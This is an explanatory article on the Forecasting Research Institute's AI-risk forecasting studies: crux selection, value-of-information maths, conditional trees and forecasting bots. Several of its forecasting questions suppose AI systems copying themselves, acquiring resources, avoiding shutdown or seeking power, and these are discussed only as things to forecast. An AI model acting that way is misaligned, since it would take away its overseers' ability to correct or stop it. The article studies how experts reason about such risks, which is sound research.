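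Both groups cared more about whether people they trusted would change their minds. If the median superforecaster put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. FRI expects the answer to this second question to widen the disagreement, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the concerned participants would then become more worried. Participants probably treated other people's changes of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to copy them.

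Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single short-term crux explains only about 5–10% of the disagreement. Several cruxes together might explain more, but FRI did not ask how participants would react to combinations. The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to change them. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

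The conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. FRI asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if there were two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median was 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question. The second figure is below the 25% they started from. People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of political attention to AI.

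### Value of discrimination and the METR crux

FRI compared cruxes by value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change the gap between two people's forecasts. VOD is positive if the gap is expected to shrink and negative if it is expected to grow. Value of information instead measures the expected change in one person's forecast.

The best shared crux was whether METR (an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for potential dangers) or a similar group would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down when operating outside a controlled setting. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

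FRI illustrates the calculation with the pair whose result was the median, a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. FRI took the geometric mean of their odds, which is equivalent to a 22.2% chance, and used that probability to weight the two possible outcomes.

VOD does not measure the gap in percentage points. It uses the logarithmic score, and asks how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. For forecasts *p* and *q*, the two gains add up to:

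(*p* − *q*) × [ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))]

The last two columns of the table follow from the pair's forecasts.

| Situation | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap on the log measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| Finding by 2030 (22.2%) | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| No finding by 2030 (77.8%) | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |
| Weighted average | | | 21.7 | 1.074 |

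On the log measure, the expected gap shrinks by about 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 points, but they got 21.48 by applying the logarithmic percentage to the gap in points. Averaging the points directly gives an expected gap of 21.7.

Yael and Blake should expect even this small convergence only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of the finding. A consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their forecast on average, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is correct. It falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is correct.

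The groups as a whole show a similar pattern. If no such finding came by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 22.8%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought such a finding had only a 1% chance of happening. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean testers had caught the danger in time for people to respond.

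Much better cruxes are possible in principle. In the report's hypothetical example, one person puts the probability of extinction at 1% and another puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but disagree about whether that growth will happen. Finding out would remove 99% of their disagreement. The actual participants were rarely in that position, because they also disagreed about what the same event would imply about the risk.

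The wording of the METR question may cause problems before 2030. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary on the forum LessWrong asked what avoiding shutdown involves, since it could mean something fairly modest or something that would take a team of human engineers. A sceptic in the study objected that a model might only barely meet the conditions, and that the question does not require it to harm anyone. With 11 people on each side, FRI could not reliably rank many of the cruxes against one another, but the METR question stayed near the top of the concerned group's list after FRI accounted for chance.

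### Longer-term expectations

The two sides' forecasts were more alike over longer periods. Both thought powerful AI would very likely exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. Powerful AI meant AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two sides also gave similar probabilities to AI doing severe harm within a thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10.

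| When severe harm from AI happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns may not add up to 100%. The sceptics thought the risk was spread over centuries, while the concerned group thought nearly all of it came before 2100.

The two groups' similar totals for severe harm were also made up of different risks. The median probability that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among sceptics and 12% among the concerned. But the sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned, 4% against 2%, to people misusing AI in ways that cause a large drop in wellbeing.

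FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned, and three sceptics answered "never". Sceptics said that even if powerful AI is 90% likely by 2100, displacement could take centuries longer because many important tasks would still need people, machines would be slower to master physical work, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They gave this last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned gave it 4%.

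The question was ambiguous. The LessWrong reader asked whether it covered people who follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems, or who gradually turn themselves into machines. Some participants did not think displacement was necessarily bad, so the 405-year gap is only a rough guide to when each side expects danger.

The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. When FRI asked what such growth would mean for the risk from AI, ten of the 22 participants said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said it would not change. Some took rapid growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it.

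### Worldviews

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future are usually wrong, while the concerned started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One concerned participant observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned multiply those of all the steps needed for survival. Either method can produce a small number. Lifland had raised the same problem with Carlsmith's six steps.

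The worldview explanation has the least direct evidence, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not measure participants' worldviews. It inferred them from participants' comments after the other explanations had left most of the gap unexplained. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of FRI's summary objected that trusting long theoretical arguments is a worldview only if the concerned group also does so on other subjects, and may be special pleading if they do it only for AI. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to build such an argument, because precedent already supports the other side. That may explain why the concerned group argues this way, but it gives no reason to think that long arguments about the future are reliable. FRI says it would like to test whether the same difference appears in debates on other subjects.

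## Measuring which forecasting questions are worth asking

Several popular questions about AI were nearly useless in the 2023 debate because neither side would have changed its forecast of catastrophe after learning the answer. At FRI, Hickman specialized in finding better questions.

### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much someone expects to learn about a distant question from the answer to a nearer one. The distant question, U, might be whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The nearer question is the crux, C. The formula is:

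VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × D(P(U|¬C), P(U))

P(U) is the person's present forecast of U, and P(C) is the chance they give the crux of happening. P(U|C) is what they would forecast for U if the crux happened, and P(U|¬C) is what they would forecast if it didn't. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a new forecast *p* and an old forecast *q*, it is:

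D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

D is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it grows as the two forecasts move apart. It is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who now believes *p* would expect from replacing *q* with *p*. VOI is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If the person's forecasts are consistent, VOI equals the mutual information between U and C.

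Mutual information is also the expected fall in uncertainty, or entropy. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A yes-or-no question has one bit of uncertainty when the forecast is 50% and none when it is 0% or 100%. The table shows an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, in which a concerned participant starts with a forecast of 25% and considers a crux with a 20% chance of happening.

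| Situation | Forecast of U | Uncertainty about U |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 0.811 bits |
| Crux happens (20%) | 6.2% | 0.335 bits |
| Crux does not happen (80%) | 29.7% | 0.878 bits |
| Weighted average of the two outcomes | 25% | 0.769 bits |

The crux is worth 0.811 − 0.769, or 0.042 bits. Learning U itself would be worth 0.811 bits, the most any question could be worth to this person, so the crux resolves about 5% of their uncertainty. FRI usually reports this percentage because a person who is already almost sure about U has very few bits to gain. In the 2023 debate, the best crux for the median concerned participant resolved 5.3% of their uncertainty, and the best for the median sceptic resolved 9.5%.

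McCaslin and colleagues define VOI the same way in the technical appendix to their study of conditional trees, but a footnote there wrongly equates the divergence for a single answer with the fall in entropy after that answer. If the crux in the example happens, the divergence is 0.178 bits, while entropy falls by 0.476 bits. The two measures agree only when averaged over both answers. VOI is that average, so the error does not affect FRI's results.

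A shocking event can have a low VOI if it is very unlikely. Suppose the same person would raise their forecast from 25% to 90% after some event but gives that event only a 0.1% chance. The divergence if it happened would be large, at 1.37 bits, but the formula multiplies this by 0.001, and the forecast would barely change if the event didn't happen. The question's VOI is about 0.0014 bits, which is 0.17% of the maximum and a thirtieth of the VOI of the crux in the table.

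VOI also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each crux. The question of whether METR would find that AI models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown rose from eighth to second on the sceptics' list, and its median VOI increased more than a hundredfold. If the concerned group is right about how likely such a finding is, the sceptics will learn much more from this question than they expect.

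### The conditional trees study

FRI used VOI to test whether interviews with experts produce better questions than forecasting websites do. The interviewees were three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Hickman was one of the study's nine authors, though three of her colleagues conducted the interviews.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the probability of AI extinction by 2100, using the XPT's definition. They then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise their estimate as much as possible. They chose the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The result was a conditional tree, a simple diagram showing how much each event would change the probability of extinction. FRI offered $1,000 for ideas that led to the highest-value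 questions. Its staff turned the interviewees' rough ideas into 75 questions, most with precise rules for deciding the answer.

Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, spent about a minute on each question. FRI used these answers, along with guesses about what experts would find useful, to choose questions for a slower round of about twenty minutes each. In the end, the superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold.

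Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.34% on average. The best website question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, reduced it by 0.28%.

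The winning question is whether, by 2050, AI will kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and the world will then fail to reduce the chance of a repeat by at least 10%. Such an outcome would certainly be informative, but it would be a very late warning. A question's VOI is no higher if its answer comes early enough to act on.

A question more useful for policy ranked first among the 2030 questions for both superforecasters and experts. It asks whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of a basic part of life. Any one of several events would count, including AI systems in one country cutting off 1% of the population from their money for a year, stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election, or restricting the movements of more than 3% of residents for three months. The expert who suggested the idea also wanted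 to require that the public response be inadequate, but FRI left that condition out of the final rules. The rules also don't require the AI to disobey anyone, so a government that deliberately used AI to enforce a mass travel ban could cause the question to resolve "yes". That would be alarming, but weaker evidence that humans are losing control of AI.

### What experts and superforecasters found informative

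Eleven experts also rated some of the questions, and four to six of them answered each one. On average, the experts gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 16.8%, compared with 0.25% among the superforecasters. The table shows the average share of uncertainty that each question would resolve.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of a basic part of life, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
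| Specialists think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence, by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI investment is high but safety is poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm, while experts put more weight on whether anyone had solved the alignment problem. If there were no aligned AGI, experts would on average raise their forecasts of extinction by half, but superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AGI would have no AGI at all.

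The experts also expected to learn much more from the later questions. Those with answers due between 2040 and 2070 would reduce their uncertainty by 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for the 2030 questions. This makes the argument hard to settle soon, and if the experts are right about how quickly AI will become dangerous, some of the most informative answers may come too late to be useful.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four leading questions, including the one about a million deaths. Their average forecast of extinction started at 0.94%. It would be about eleven times as high if all four events happened, and about a third as high if none did. The starting level was up from 0.25% in the main survey months earlier because two people had roughly quadrupled their own forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues think either recent events or working through the scenarios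 may have caused this.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ninefold advantage depends on very few people. One superforecaster supplied most of the 3.55% average for the question about AI shutting people out. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for half of the extinction risk they saw (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), and learning whether it happened would resolve 25% of their uncertainty. Of the other seven, three would not change their forecasts and one would lower theirs. Those seven scores average about 0.5%. Without this one person's answer, the ninefold advantage would fall to about sixfold.

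Unlikely events usually score low, and this answer is an exception only because FRI reports percentages. The forecaster was so sure that AI would not cause extinction that they had just 0.011 bits of uncertainty to resolve. A quarter of that is 0.003 bits, about a fifteenth of what the concerned participant in the earlier example would gain from a crux that resolves 5% of their uncertainty.

The ratings were also unstable. The question about AI shutting people out had scored 1.8%, not 25%, when the same superforecaster spent a minute on it. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's one-minute and twenty-minute VOI scores was close to zero. A question about growth in deep learning revenue scored zero with every superforecaster in the one-minute round, then ranked second among the 2030 questions in the twenty-minute round.

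This casts doubt on FRI's choice of which questions to discard, since it relied partly on the quick round. For that round, FRI had asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views well to stand in for them. Their rankings of the 2030 questions were negatively correlated with the experts' own ratings. The experts rated a question about AI buying goods without human involvement second among the 2030 questions, though FRI had picked it at random from the low-ranked half. FRI may therefore have dropped some of the best questions for people worried about AI.

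Another weakness of the comparison with websites is that only the superforecasters rated all ten website questions. Experts saw two of them, and ranked the one about AI matching human intelligence third out of thirteen. The study is decent evidence that interviews can produce questions that sceptical superforecasters find more informative than popular ones, but it provides little evidence that concerned experts would too.

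Even a precise VOI score depends on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. FRI suggests surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their forecasts of extinction changed as they had predicted.

The more immediate obstacle is the amount of labor involved. FRI needed 24 interviews and a team of question writers, and it found that experts were much less keen to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview and trying language models for some of the work.

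### Hickman and Agrawal's method

Hickman developed a more flexible version of the method with Rajashree Agrawal, whom she met through a summer mentorship project run by the research group Epoch AI with FRI. They worked on it from 2023 to 2024 and described it in *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* (Hickman and Agrawal, 2025). FRI had mainly used conditional forecasts to judge questions, but Hickman and Agrawal also use them to help people work out what they think.

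Hickman and Agrawal picture predictability as a ladder. Subjects that people understand through science and mathematics, such as the weather, are at the top. Elections and economic indicators are in the middle, where precise models work less well but people have enough experience for a crowd's average forecast to be useful. New technologies and their effects on society are at the bottom, because experts disagree about both the probabilities and what causes what. Hickman and Agrawal want to move these subjects up the ladder by getting experts to explain the reasoning behind their forecasts.

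In their example, an expert begins with a rough 10% forecast for U. The expert then considers a related event, estimates its probability, and forecasts U both with and without it. Combining these answers gives a new forecast of 13%. Invented figures show how this could happen. If the event has a 20% chance, and the expert would put U at 25% with it and 10% without it, the combined forecast is:

0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 10% = 13%

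The estimate changed because the expert noticed a route to U that the first estimate left out, not because anything happened in the world. They can then treat the event the same way, asking what would make it more or less likely, and build up a network of questions.

The new number is not necessarily better than the old one. Hickman's forecast about Xi Jinping went wrong because a detailed model led her away from a sensible overall judgment. The network is more clearly useful for comparing two people's views, since each can see which events the other considers important and which they have overlooked.

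Hickman and Agrawal think that a shared list of questions, like the one in the 2023 debate, can fail to show why people disagree. People may reason with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to understand the world. In one example, Arjun thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so two questions about how a government would handle different crises seem almost redundant to him. Bernice thinks a government could handle one crisis well and the other badly, so she needs both answers. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each should forecast on the other's tree. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters, or how closely the events are connected.

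Knowing how events are connected matters because someone who sees ten cruxes as signs of the same underlying trend would learn much less from all ten than their separate VOI scores suggest. But forecasting on someone else's tree takes even more of the experts' time, which was already the scarcest resource in FRI's study.

The expert who moved from 10% to 13% gave inconsistent answers, since the original forecast does not match the conditional ones. FRI's survey asked people to revise answers that broke the rules of probability. But Hickman and Agrawal keep inconsistent answers, arguing that a crux must be informative if thinking about it changed someone's mind.

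Keeping uncorrected forecasts changes what the score measures. With the invented figures above, the formula gives 0.027 bits if P(U) stays at 10%, but 0.020 bits if the expert first corrects it to 13%. The expert gains the extra 0.007 bits by thinking about the question, before the answer is known. The extra could also come from carelessness. Someone who says 10% at first, then 13% whether or not the crux happens, would give an irrelevant crux a positive score. It would be better to report the two parts separately, to distinguish questions worth thinking about from those whose answers are worth waiting for.

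Hickman and Agrawal also published code for the calculation. The comments label the result as bits, but the code uses base-10 logarithms, so a crux worth one bit scores only 0.301. This doesn't change how questions rank, or their percentages of the maximum if the maximum uses the same base. FRI's VOI figures for the 2023 debate also fit base-10 logarithms, so converting them to bits means multiplying by about 3.32.

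A small trial in 2023 suggested that a language model could take over some of the work. At Manifest, a forecasting conference, Hickman and Agrawal had half the participants write cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts that were used to score these cruxes and others written by a version of GPT-3.5 that Hickman and Agrawal had trained for the task. The forecasters did not know which cruxes came from the model. On average, the model's cruxes scored higher. The human writers were conference-goers working in a single session, so the result does not show that the model could have matched FRI's experts. But GPT-3.5 was already old in 2023, and current models are far more capable.

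### Linked questions and forecasting bots at Metaculus

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues brought these ideas to a larger audience by inviting Metaculus users to forecast the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100, the answers to four of the most informative questions from the study, and the probability of extinction given each possible answer to those questions.

Hickman later worked on connecting the site's questions more generally. In February 2026, she announced a contest with a $5,000 prize pool for people who linked related questions in the site's spring tournament. Metaculus would give each participant a bot that used a language model and the participant's links to make forecasts. Prizes depended on how well the bots did against a similar bot without links. Later that month, Hickman and Deger Turan published *Map the Future Before You Build It*.

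The contest measures whether knowing about related questions makes forecasts more accurate. VOI scores cannot test this, because they reflect only how informative someone expects a question to be. The contest can give results within months because the tournament's questions resolve quickly. A good result would show that links between questions help bots, but people may need different help. It would also leave open whether links help with questions about 2100.

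In February 2025, Hickman also published a comparison of bots with professional forecasters for the last quarter of 2024, titled *Bots Are Closing The Gap*. The bots scored −8.9, up from −11.3 in the previous quarter, where a negative score means that the professionals did better. When readers objected to the title, Hickman conceded that it was "a bit dramatic" and that the improvement was small and not statistically significant. She also said that several bots were certainly better than the median Metaculus user, though as a team they did somewhat worse than the site's combined forecast, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

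These results are two years old. Simple bots using OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 were among the stronger entrants, and both models are now far behind the best available. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether professionals still have an advantage.

One crux in the 2023 debate was whether an AI system in 2030 would be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The median concerned participant gave this a 33% chance and the median sceptic gave it 19%. Neither group thought the result would reveal much about the danger. The concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe was 26% if the AI was more accurate and 21% if it was not, while the sceptics' was 0.20% and 0.10%.

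Accurate AI forecasters could still make the search for good questions much faster, since they could rate thousands of possible cruxes in the time an expert takes to rate one. But those ratings would show what would change the AI's forecast. FRI's attempt to have close colleagues stand in for experts suggests that it is hard to predict what would change someone else's mind.
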